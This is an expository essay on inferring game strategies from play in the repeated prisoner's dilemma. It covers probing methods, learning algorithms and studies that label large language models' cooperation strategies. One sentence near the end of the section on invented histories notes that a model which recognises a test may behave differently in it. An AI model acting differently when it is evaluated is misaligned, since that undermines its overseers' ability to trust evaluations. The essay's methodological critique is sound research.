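An observer can predict behaviour successfully without having found the right strategy. A theorem from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) explains why. It concerns players in an infinitely repeated game who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. The beliefs have to be compatible with the strategies actually in use, which roughly means that a player never gives zero probability to something that can happen. Under this condition, the players eventually predict the future course of the game accurately.

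The theorem concerns only the game the players actually play, so it doesn't imply that they learn what would happen if somebody acted differently. Suppose Bob is playing Tit-for-Tat, but Ann thinks he is equally likely to be playing Tit-for-Tat or Grim. If Ann cooperates in every round, so does Bob. She predicts all his moves correctly, but even after a million rounds she still thinks the two strategies are equally likely.

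Ann could find out by defecting once and then cooperating. Bob would defect in the next round under either rule, but in the round after that he would cooperate under Tit-for-Tat and defect under Grim. With the earlier payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, Ann would gain 4 points in the round in which she defects, lose 6 in the next, and have an even chance of losing Bob's cooperation permanently. If the probability of another round is at least 2/3, she expects to score more by cooperating throughout. A player can therefore have good reason never to collect the evidence that would identify a partner's strategy.

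Kalai and Lehrer show that players who also maximise their own payoffs will end up playing approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Nachbar (1996) found that cautious beliefs may not lead to this result, because learning to predict an opponent can conflict with choosing the best reply. A player's best reply may be a strategy that the opponent's beliefs don't allow for, so cautious beliefs and many rounds of play aren't enough to guarantee accurate prediction.

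Testing a strategy classification establishes its predictive accuracy only for the kinds of history tested. A program that perfectly predicts a model's moves during steady cooperation may be completely wrong about how the model responds to a defection.

### Waiting for errors

Execution errors make a single record harder to interpret, but they also put players in situations they would otherwise never reach. Suppose two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. Both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the one after. Two AllC players would return to cooperation immediately. Two Tit-for-Tat players would take turns defecting until another error interrupted them.

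In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) worked out how much an observer can learn this way. In their model, everyone in a population follows the same deterministic memory-one rule and makes the wrong move with a small probability ε. The opening move hardly matters in the long run, so there are 16 possible rules. For each of many separate pairs of players, the observer sees the outcome of one round and what the players did next.

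The table shows roughly how often each outcome occurs for four of the rules when ε is 1%. The "Lenient" rule defects only after mutual defection.

| Rule that both players follow | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Lenient | 97.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Tit-for-Tat is easy to identify because each error affects play for many rounds. All four outcomes become common, and the observer soon sees how the players respond to each. The other three rules correct most errors quickly, so the observer sees almost only mutual cooperation. A similar problem arises when nearly everyone defects. AllD, the memory-one version of Grim, and a rule that cooperates only after a round in which exactly one player cooperated then look almost the same.

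The observer needs far more than 1/ε observations to separate the rules in either of these groups, which means far more than 100 when players slip in 1% of rounds and far more than 20 when they slip in 5%. Kim and colleagues also examined a smaller number of observations, about 1/√ε, for error rates from one in a hundred to one in a million. An observer who began by considering the three rules in a group equally likely still considered them equally likely after that many observations.

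Watching one pair for a long time can be slower still. AllC and the lenient rule differ only after mutual defection, which two cooperating players reach only if both slip in the same round. With an error rate of ε, this happens about once every 1/ε² rounds, or every 400 rounds at 5%. Ten-round games are often too short for even one slip that a player can respond to, since a slip in round 10 comes too late. If two players with any of the four rules that fit steady cooperation each slip 5% of the time, they get through the first nine rounds without a slip in 40% of games. At 1%, the figure is 83%. Han and colleagues cite the result by Kim and colleagues as a reason to report only which strategy a model's play resembles.

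The uncertainty also affects which strategy an observer should choose. Kim and colleagues use a game in which cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner a benefit of 1. The best memory-one reply to AllD is always AllD. But an observer who sees almost universal defection, and can't tell which of the three defecting rules is behind it, expects to do better with Win-Stay-Lose-Shift if c is below 16/33. If the population is playing AllD, that choice is a mistake, although it is the best one given what the observer has seen.

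This method of learning from errors assumes that the observer can recognise an error. If a model cooperates for six rounds and then defects, it may have slipped, or its rule may have called for defection in round 7. If it slipped, its next few moves show how its rule responds to an accident. But if the defection was part of the rule, an observer who treats it as an accident will infer the wrong rule. Modellers avoid this difficulty by fixing a small, constant error rate in advance, but a language model's error rate need not be small or constant.

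### Does simplicity pick the right candidate?

One reply is that observers should choose the simplest strategy that fits. Without a particular reason, nobody would suspect a machine of cooperating for exactly ten rounds and then defecting for ever. Observers also need some preference of this kind to predict anything new, because the 2¹⁰¹³ remaining strategies split evenly on every unseen history.

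But preferring simple strategies in general doesn't mean that the simplest one is usually correct. As a finite-state machine, AllC needs one state, while Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and Grim need two. An observer who always chose the simplest rule would therefore label every record of mutual cooperation AllC. For the laboratory treatment most favourable to cooperation, Bland's estimates from the previous section put AllC at 16% at most. If those estimates are roughly right, the label would be wrong for about five out of six volunteers who cooperated steadily with a cooperative partner. Knowing how common each strategy is in the population helps much more here than counting states.

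Simplicity also depends on how the observer describes the strategies. Tit-for-Tat and Grim have two states each, so they are equally simple by number of states. Written as programs, Tit-for-Tat might be "return the partner's last move" and Grim "defect if the partner has ever defected". Which program is shorter depends on the commands the programming language provides. Neither measure is an obvious choice for a language model, whose training text probably discusses Tit-for-Tat far more often than most other rules.

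The strongest argument for simplicity is that it improves prediction, and Nay and Gilligan's study is a good test of this. They used 135,388 decisions people made in repeated prisoner's dilemmas across several laboratory studies. A genetic algorithm started with 175 random machines, kept and recombined the ones that predicted best, and randomly altered some. The researchers trained it on 80% of the decisions and tested the result on the rest. In their experience, adding states at first improves predictions on new data but later makes them worse, because the machine begins to fit chance patterns in the training data. A preference for fewer states helps prevent this.

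The best two-state machine, which Nay and Gilligan call "noisy grim", cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else. It predicted 82% of the test decisions, compared with 77% for Tit-for-Tat and 72% for ordinary Grim. All three have two states, so the differences in accuracy came from the data.

Noisy grim is the memory-one version of Grim, so the two prescribe the same moves to a player who never departs from the rule. They differ only after a departure, for example when the player cooperates at the same time as the partner during the punishment phase. Noisy grim then returns to cooperation, while Grim keeps defecting. The volunteers departed from these rules often enough for the researchers to see the difference. With more consistent players, the two strategies would have scored the same, and a preference for simplicity would not have distinguished them.

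Testing on new data has the same limitation, because the test games usually come from the same kind of play as the training games. If both contain only mutual cooperation, AllC, Tit-for-Tat and Grim all predict the test moves perfectly. Preferring simple rules can even lead to the wrong prediction when a player has reason to follow a more complicated one. In a game with ten announced rounds, for example, a player might cooperate for nine and defect in the last. This rule needs more states than AllC or Tit-for-Tat, so after nine rounds of mutual cooperation an observer with this preference will predict cooperation in the tenth.

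## Can an observer separate rival strategies by choosing the situation?

A record of steady cooperation fits AllC, Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and Grim equally well, but an observer who controls the partner can tell the four apart within ten rounds. The observer needs a probe, meaning a history or opponent chosen because the rival strategies predict different moves there. Suppose the partner is a script that cooperates in every round except 5 and 8, whatever the player does. Players who never slip would respond like this:

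| Round | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| AllC | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |

In round 6, AllC still cooperates and the other three retaliate. Tit-for-Tat returns to cooperation in round 7. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift has just earned 10 points by defecting against a cooperator, so it keeps defecting, as Grim does. Both would continue to defect for as long as the partner cooperated, so an observer could never tell them apart if the partner defected only once. The partner defects again in round 8, which leaves both players with only 2 points. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift therefore switches to cooperation in round 9, while Grim keeps defecting.

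At a 5% error rate, where each round that separates two rules multiplies the odds by 19, a player who doesn't slip gives these odds in favour of its actual rule:

| Player's actual rule | Against AllC | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Against Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | – | 361 | 361 | 2,476,099 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 361 | – | 361 | 6,859 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 6,859 | 6,859 | – | 361 |
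| Grim | 2,476,099 | 6,859 | 19 | – |

The weakest result is for a Grim player, where the odds favour Grim over Win-Stay-Lose-Shift by only 19 to 1. On that record, the two strategies' predictions differ only in round 9. After the player defects against a cooperator in that round, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift also prescribes defection in round 10. An observer who initially considered the four strategies equally likely would end up 95% confident in Grim. A Win-Stay-Lose-Shift player whose only slip came in round 9 would make the same ten moves and be mislabelled as Grim. If the observer ran the probe again from the start and the player made the same moves, the odds would rise to 361 to 1.

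The probe also can't show how Tit-for-Tat responds to mutual defection, because a Tit-for-Tat player facing this script never reaches it. A rule called Forgiver, which differs from Tit-for-Tat only in cooperating after mutual defection, therefore makes the same ten moves. The partner can separate the two rules by defecting in rounds 5 and 6. The player and the partner then both defect in round 6, and in round 7 Forgiver cooperates while Tit-for-Tat defects. An observer who had never thought of Forgiver would have no reason to run this second test.

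Choosing the history also makes the result depend less on the observer's own leanings. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, volunteers built finite-state models to fit records of play. They could identify unconditional, punishment and counting strategies when the records were enough to tell them apart. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer a punishment strategy.

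### Distinguishing sequences and L*

Computer scientists who test machines call a series of inputs a distinguishing sequence if it produces a different series of outputs from every possible starting state. If we treat the four candidate strategies as starting states of one machine, the partner moves D, C, D form a distinguishing sequence. In rounds 2 to 4, AllC plays CCC, Tit-for-Tat plays DCD, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift plays DDC and Grim plays DDD. No shorter sequence works, because three of the four strategies respond to the first defection with D, and one more response, which can only be C or D, cannot separate all three.

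To find such a sequence, the observer must know every candidate's complete rule. Even then, such a sequence may not exist, because an input that separates one pair of candidates can put another pair into the same state, and no later input will separate that pair. The observer can avoid this problem by restarting the player before each game. In each game, the observer picks any two remaining candidates, plays a sequence that separates them, and drops at least one. If the true rule is on the list and the player never makes a mistake, four candidates take at most three games.

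In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that can identify a finite-state machine without a list of candidates. Applied to a game, it uses two kinds of query:

- A membership query asks what the player does after a given sequence of partner moves.
- An equivalence query proposes a complete machine. A teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a sequence after which the proposed machine makes the wrong move.

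Suppose the player follows Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. Three membership queries show that the player cooperates at the opening, after C and after D. One state is enough to explain these answers, so the algorithm proposes AllC. The teacher supplies a counterexample in which the player defects after two defections by the partner, so the first defection must have changed the player's state, although it didn't change the next move. After a few more membership queries, the algorithm produces the correct three-state machine.

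L* needs at most n equivalence queries to learn a machine with n states. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample. If the teacher always gave the shortest counterexample, L* would need at most about 5,000 membership queries to learn a ten-state player, while covering every sequence of partner moves would take 262,144 games.

This saving depends on the teacher, who must already know the player's strategy. By Moore's theorem, no finite experiment can replace the teacher unless the observer knows a limit on the number of states. Without a limit, the observer can test the proposed machine on randomly chosen sequences. If it predicts the right move in all 300 tests, the observer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of sequences chosen in the same way. But if the player defects only after ten rounds of cooperation,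 shorter tests would not reveal it.

L* also assumes that every membership query begins from the same starting state. Once a Grim player has started retaliating, for example, the observer needs a new game to query its cooperative phase again. If the player sometimes slips, the observer would also have to repeat each query and take the most common answer.

### Asking people for their strategies

Human volunteers can't be reset between games because they remember earlier ones. Economists have therefore asked them to write down what they would do in situations that may never come up, and then used those instructions to play for money.

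To test strategy estimation, Dal Bó and Fréchette had volunteers specify a memory-one rule to play in their place, in games with continuation probabilities of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. Volunteers could not describe longer rules in this format, but in another treatment they chose from a list that included more complex strategies. Stating a strategy did not change how much people cooperated.

Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, removed that restriction. They recruited 116 students and analysed the 82 who passed a test on the instructions. After at least ten ordinary games, the students wrote "if this, then that" rules of any length, such as "if we both cooperated in the last three rounds, defect". When several rules applied, the longest one determined the move. The students revised their rules over ten games in which they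 could still override them, and in the last of these games they overrode them in only 2% of rounds. The rules then ran automatically for 30 games. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

About 60% of the students' rule sets matched none of 20 standard strategies exactly. To see how similar the rule sets were, Romero and Rosokha ran them against 100 random sequences of partner moves and grouped those that responded alike. They also applied the usual strategy frequency estimation to the moves from the automatic games. The two methods gave similar shares:

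| Strategy | Estimated from moves | Grouping of the written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 33% | 30% |
| AllD | 12% | 12% |
| Grim | 12% | 21% |
| Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | 10% | 12% |

The random sequences were necessary because ordinary play is repetitive. Romero and Rosokha paired each of the eight most common strategies with all eight, making 64 pairings, and found only eight different sequences of moves. One was all cooperation and another all defection. Some strategies can be told apart only if the partner defects at least three times and then cooperates, which hardly ever happens when people play each other.

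Both columns also miss written rules that defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation. At some point, 40 of the 82 students had such a rule, and 33 of them used one. Many students wrote something like the machine that cooperates for ten rounds and then defects, so that machine is less contrived than it may look. These rules can make the same choices as Tit-for-Tat or Grim after most histories and still change the outcome of a long game. In simulations with the full rule sets, cooperation fell from 69% in the first four rounds to 54% in the last four. When Romero and Rosokha deleted every rule that used more than one round of history, it fell only to 66%.

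Stated strategies are good evidence, but they can go out of date. Some of the students went back to choosing each move themselves after the automatic games, and their group's cooperation rate rose from 56% to 76%. Romero and Rosokha suggest these students were still learning.

### Asking people what they expect

An observer can also learn more than the moves show by asking players what they think their partner will do. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) did this with 302 volunteers in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. One group played games of exactly eight rounds, and the other played games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. After four games without these questions, players had to state in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, and they could earn money for accurate answers.

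After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players put the chance of cooperation in round 8 above 95% when the game had no fixed end, but below 60% when round 8 was the last. They had seen identical play in the two treatments, so nothing in the record of that game explained the lower estimate.

An observer can also use a series of such answers to work out which strategies a player expects to meet. In an example from Aoyagi and colleagues, the player considers only AllD, AllC and Grim possible and gives a 60% chance of cooperation in round 1, which leaves 40% for AllD. The player then defects while the partner cooperates, and now gives only a 10% chance of cooperation in round 2. AllC would cooperate there and Grim would defect, so the original 60% must have been 6% AllC and 54% Grim.

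The researchers estimated the players' own strategies from their moves and didn't check those estimates against stated strategies. Still, the experiment shows how unreliable individual labels can be. In the games without a fixed end, Tit-for-Tat made up an estimated 36% of the population but 59% of the individual labels, while Grim made up 18% of the population but only 9% of the labels. Few rounds distinguished the two strategies, so a player's moves often provided too little evidence to outweigh the fact that Tit-for-Tat was more common.

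### Showing a language model an invented history

Language models are much easier to probe than people. When a model receives each prompt separately, earlier prompts don't affect its answer. Researchers can have different models play the same scripted opponent, as in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). They can also leave out the opponent and state in the prompt what happened in the previous round.

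Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, took this second approach with models that newer ones have since replaced. Their prompt describes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and calls the two moves L and R, without mentioning cooperation or defection. It then states what each player chose in the previous round and asks for a single letter. Another version asks for the opening move. The researchers put each of the five questions to each model 50 times. The table shows how often the models cooperated:

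| Model | First move | After R | After S | After T | After P | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous Tit-for-Tat |

(Generous Tit-for-Tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. GPT-5 falls about halfway between Forgiver and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.)

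The same models also played each other in 15 games, with a prompt stating that the interaction would last at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, so a classifier would have received 30 identical records, even though the direct questions had revealed clear differences between the models. The two-defection probe would have separated some of the models, but not Claude's Forgiver from Tit-for-Tat, which one direct question about mutual defection can distinguish.

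With all five answers, an observer can calculate how a rule would do against opponents the model has never played. Pal and colleagues ran simulated tournaments between the inferred rules in 15 versions of the experiment, and Claude's rule came first in 12. These calculations assume that a model would respond to a real defection as it responds to a description of one. The live games don't test this assumption because nobody defected, so they tested only the opening move and the response to mutual cooperation.

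An invented history can also be hard to interpret. The prompt may show that the model defected against a cooperator, but not whether it was retaliating or taking advantage. Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two previous rounds in the prompt, and some answers changed completely. With one round shown, Claude cooperated 50 times out of 50 after defecting against a cooperator (T). With two rounds shown, it did so only if the partner had exploited it in the round before T, and otherwise defected every time. Claude also always cooperated after mutual cooperation when it saw one round, but never when a second round showed that the partner had exploited it just before.

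The extra round changes GPT-4o's label too. When the partner had exploited GPT-4o two rounds earlier and both had cooperated since, the model cooperated 43 times out of 50, whereas a Grim player would still be retaliating. This behaviour is much closer to Nay and Gilligan's "noisy grim". The original five questions couldn't have separated Grim from noisy grim, because none of them included a defection followed by mutual cooperation.

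*The Memory Curse* (2026) varies how many past rounds models can see and reports that they cooperate less when they can see more. A rule inferred from one-round prompts may therefore not describe a deployed agent that can see its whole history.

### Wording and untested histories

Small changes in the prompt can change a model's strategy. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence saying that the interaction would end with probability 0.01 after each round, Llama switched from Generous Tit-for-Tat to Grim, defecting 50 times out of 50 after S, T and P. A 1% chance of ending gives a player little reason to change its strategy so much.

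Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt had an even larger effect on Claude, whose inferred strategy changed from Forgiver to AllD. The original prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points, so the new sentence added almost no information about the payoffs. GPT-5 still cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. An inferred strategy therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and an observer who wants to predict a deployed system has to test it with the prompt it will receive.

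The five questions also omit the round number. In a second set of live games, the prompt specified exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game, while the other four models always cooperated. In the original experiment, GPT-5 had cooperated after mutual cooperation 50 times out of 50, so a prediction based on that answer would have been wrong about its last move.

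Repeating a question gives a more precise estimate of how a model answers it, but doesn't show how the model would answer other questions. Even 50 identical answers are compatible with a model that gives the other answer up to about 7% of the time. An observer might also overlook a cue that matters, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

In a short game, an observer could test a language model against every sequence of partner moves. Ten rounds would require 512 games, too many for a human volunteer but easy for a computer to run with a model. If the model always made the same move after the same history, the results would show its complete strategy for that game and prompt. Twenty rounds would require 524,288 games, and changing a sentence in the prompt could mean running them all again.

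## What have strategy classifiers found in language models?

Most published strategy labels for language models come from ten-round games between two copies of a model. Researchers don't choose the sequences of moves that arise in these games, though they could test a model against every sequence of partner moves.

Huynh and colleagues labelled games of this kind in December 2025, using language models that newer ones have since replaced. Their classifier was the recurrent network (LSTM) that reached about 94% accuracy on simulated games with 5% errors. Its possible labels were AllC, AllD, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. They kept a game only if the network gave its top label a probability above 0.9 for both players. The table shows the shares they reported for "Agent 1", the player listed first in each game.

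| Model | AllC | Tit-for-Tat | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | AllD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.7% | – | 29.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | – | 46.5% | – |
| Mistral Large | 26.1% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 29.3% | 34.1% | 10.2% |

(Dashes mark shares that they don't state. GPT-4o's figure for Tit-for-Tat is what remains after the other three.)

Some of these results are contradicted elsewhere in the paper. The conclusion describes Llama as frequently defaulting to AllD, although nearly half of Llama's labels are Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The appendix describes Agent 1 as predominantly an AllD player, although AllD is Agent 1's rarest label in the two models for which the paper reports a full set of shares.

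The accounts of prompt language disagree even more:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Most AllD | Arabic, then Vietnamese | English |
| High AllC | French and Chinese | Vietnamese |
| High Tit-for-Tat | French, with Chinese low | Chinese |
| High Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | English and Chinese | French |

The main text and the appendix use different labelling procedures, which might explain why they disagree. In the main text, Huynh and colleagues combined the network's label with every other strategy that matched the record under fixed rules. They say the appendix uses the network's predictions alone. If this explains the disagreement, the finding about languages depends on the labelling procedure.

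Huynh and colleagues nevertheless offer cultural explanations for both sets of results. The main text suggests that training data carry cultural tendencies from each language. The appendix attributes defection in English to individualistic writing and cooperation in Vietnamese to community-minded norms. The two sets of results order the languages in opposite ways, and if a cultural explanation can fit both, either result gives little support for it.

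### What a score above 0.9 shows

Huynh and colleagues used the 0.9 threshold to remove ambiguous play and took a high score to mean that a record closely follows one of the four strategies. But the four scores must add up to 1, so a high score shows only that one strategy fits the record better than the other three.

If both players toss a coin in every round, none of the four strategies describes either of them, and even the closest one gets 3.3 of a player's ten moves wrong on average. Yet an ideal classifier that assumes the four strategies are equally common and that players slip 5% of the time would assign one strategy a probability above 0.9 in about 68% of these records. Matching one more move than another strategy makes a strategy 19 times as probable as that one, which is usually enough to put it above 0.9.

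A trained network might be more or less confident than this about coin tosses, which don't appear in its training data. Huynh and colleagues don't report how many moves the winning strategies got wrong, so readers can't tell how many of the labels describe the play well.

The threshold also excludes some games that a strategy fits perfectly. For a record of steady cooperation, an ideal classifier would give AllC, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift one third each, so the threshold would exclude the game. No record that two strategies fit equally well should score above 0.5. Yet Huynh and colleagues say their shares come from high-confidence predictions in which they split "composite" labels into separate strategies. If records with several exact fits did pass the threshold, the network was more confident than the moves justified.

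Splitting the labels also affects the shares. If a model cooperates with its copy in every round of every game, and each game counts once for every strategy that fits, its shares will be one third AllC, one third Tit-for-Tat and one third Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The model has done the same thing every time, but its shares make its behaviour look varied. GPT-4o's shares look rather like this with some AllD added, although nobody can tell whether split labels are the reason without knowing how many there were.

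### Exact, ambiguous and unmatched records

Many of the same researchers avoided these problems in their 2026 follow-up, which the Royal Society journal *Interface Focus* has accepted. Han and colleagues had five models play 10,000 games, again each against a copy of itself. They varied the size of the payoffs, the prompt language and a line telling each player that it was cooperative or selfish. They also tested a sixth model, which they report separately because its maker had marked it as a preview, for a total of 12,000 games and 24,000 individual records.

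They first applied exact matching to each record, with three possible results:

- If exactly one of the four strategies fits, the record gets that label.
- If several fit, the record is ambiguous, and an LSTM chooses among those that fit.
- If none fits, the record is unmatched, and the LSTM chooses among all four.

The next table shows how the labels arose across all six models:

| Label | Records | Only this strategy fits | Several fit | None fits |
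|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 11,312 | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| AllD | 7,439 | 35.6% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 2,277 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 2,972 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |

About 60% of the records fit none of the four strategies. Only about 190 of the 24,000 records fit Tit-for-Tat alone or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift alone, yet more than a fifth of the play was labelled as one of these two strategies.

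The AllC figures also need care, because more than a third of those labels reflect how the LSTM breaks ties. It labelled all but about 20 of roughly 4,190 ambiguous records AllC, although the other possible strategies for each record fitted the moves just as well.

A model may be following a rule even if its record doesn't exactly match any strategy, because a single slip prevents an exact match. Han and colleagues therefore also counted how many moves the closest strategy predicted incorrectly. The averages were about 0.7 for Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20, 1.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 2.1 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano.

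If these mismatches were all slips, Claude and GPT would have an error rate of about 21%. The LSTM's accuracy on simulated games was 98.5% when players slipped in at most 5% of rounds, but fell to 93.6% at an error rate of 10% and 81.1% at 20%. Han and colleagues therefore describe the labels for these two models as their weakest evidence.

The 81.1% figure also holds only if the player follows one of the four strategies. Even a record generated by coin tosses has about a one-in-five chance of matching at least one of them with two or fewer mismatches in ten.

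### A pattern that none of the four strategies has

Han and colleagues also measured how models responded to the previous round without using any labels. Let r, s, t and p be the rates of cooperation after R, S, T and P. Two quantities then separate the influence of the partner's last move from that of the player's own:

reciprocity = (r + t − s − p) / 2

persistence = (r + s − t − p) / 2

Tit-for-Tat has a reciprocity of 1. All four candidate strategies have a persistence of 0, because none of them involves a tendency to repeat one's own last move. But all five models scored higher on persistence than on reciprocity:

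| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

A classifier with only these four candidates can't report such a tendency, however strong it is.

But the highest persistence scores may not describe individual players. In about 60% of their records, Qwen and Grok either cooperated in every round or never cooperated. Pooling unconditional cooperators with unconditional defectors produces high persistence even if no player's choices depend on the previous round. This matters less for Claude, which played that way in only 9% of its records, but Claude's persistence is also barely higher than its reciprocity.

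### Changing the units changes the label

Han and colleagues designed the 2026 study mainly to test what happens when every penalty in the payoff table is multiplied by the same number. They used ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. The four penalties are 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 with the smallest multiplier, and 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 with the largest. The multiplier doesn't change the best reply to any opponent, so a player who cares only about minimising the penalties has no reason to play differently.

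All five models did play differently:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, because differences this large almost never appeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the multipliers among the games.

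The labels changed along with the cooperation rates. With a multiplier of 0.01, the classifier labelled 66.5% of Grok's records AllD. With a multiplier of 2, it labelled 3.8% AllD and 81.5% AllC. An observer who ran only one of these experiments would call Grok a habitual defector or a habitual cooperator, depending on the multiplier.

Higher stakes did not consistently bring more cooperation. Grok's cooperation in English rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at a multiplier of 10, fell to 72% at 100 and returned to 100% at 1,000. Other models moved in different directions, so averaging across all five models shrank the overall difference to 0.154.

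Much of Grok's change already appeared in its opening move, before the partner had done anything, so the history of play can't explain the initial difference. Many other explanations remain possible. Han and colleagues suggest that small decimals may be unusual in the models' training data, or that the fixed story and persona may influence the models more when the numbers are small. They also found that printing three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation by about one percentage point, while multiplying the payoffs by ten changed it by nearly ten points.

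### When "selfish" produces cooperation

Qwen and Grok both cooperated more when the persona line in the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. Across all scales and languages, Qwen cooperated in 79.8% of rounds with the selfish persona and 7.2% with the cooperative one. Grok's gap was smaller but appeared at every scale.

For Claude and Gemini, the direction of the cooperative persona's effect depended on the size of the numbers. At the eight larger scales, the persona raised cooperation by 21 percentage points for Claude and 22 for Gemini. At the two smallest scales, it lowered cooperation by 22 and 46 points. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, responded in the expected direction throughout.

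Han and colleagues think the story in the prompt is probably ambiguous. It describes a criminal interrogation, in which a suspect could cooperate with either a partner or the authorities. A "cooperative" suspect might help the authorities by giving up the partner, which the researchers would score as defection. They present this as the most likely explanation but don't claim to have established it.

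Another possible explanation is that Qwen mistook the penalties in the payoff table for rewards, which would make Option A the cooperative choice. Qwen chose A in about 93% of rounds with a cooperative persona and B in about 80% with a selfish one, which is roughly what it would do if it made this mistake and followed its persona.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts, which mention penalties but ask for the highest reward, could encourage that mistake, but they make up only two fifths of the games and can't account for the whole result. If the model's choices reversed completely in both languages and the other three showed no gap, the overall gap would be 40 percentage points, and Qwen's was 73. For the mistake to explain the whole gap, Qwen would also have had to misread some of the English, French or Vietnamese prompts. This is plausible, since Huynh and colleagues thought that Claude 3.5 Haiku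 was maximising penalties by mistake in Vietnamese when the numbers were small.

Huynh and colleagues also ran a three-player game in which each player could contribute to a common pool or keep its resources. The selfish persona reduced contributions to 2% or less in all three models they tested. The prompt for this game explained what contributing meant, so there was less room for confusion. But the models were older and the game was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

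The Qwen model instructed to be cooperative cooperated 7.2% of the time, so most of its records are close to AllD (always defect). It may have been following the instruction, but with a different interpretation of whom to cooperate with or of what the numbers mean. In either case, it would be wrong to infer from AllD that the model intended to exploit its partner.

Removing the story while keeping the payoff table would help separate the two explanations. Another option is to ask the model what the payoffs are, as Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) did in *Nicer Than Humans* before interpreting any moves. They asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 about the rules, past moves and current scores, and revised the prompt until Llama 2's answers were mostly correct. With the final prompt, the three models' accuracy on most questions was between 80% and 100%. Wrong answers would be a good reason to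 distrust any strategy label, though correct answers don't prove that a model uses the information when it chooses its moves.

### Longer games and different opponents

Fontana and colleagues then had each model play 100-round games against a partner that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They repeated every condition 100 times and used strategy frequency estimation with a longer list of candidate strategies, including Grim.

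Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled Grim when the partner cooperated less than about 60% of the time and AllC when the partner cooperated more often. Llama 3 resembled Grim however often the partner cooperated. It cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds against every partner that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds against one that never did.

The labels for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 stop fitting when the partner changes, so they can't be the models' strategies for the game as a whole. A player that really followed Grim, for example, would still follow it against a more cooperative partner. The label for Llama 3 has better support because it holds across partners.

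Even so, random partners are a weak test of Grim. A partner that cooperates half the time first defects in round 2 on average. Grim then defects for the rest of the game, so it makes nearly all the same moves as AllD, and only the first few rounds distinguish the two. The models also saw the moves of only the ten most recent rounds, together with running totals, so the defection that first made a player retaliate would soon disappear from the log.

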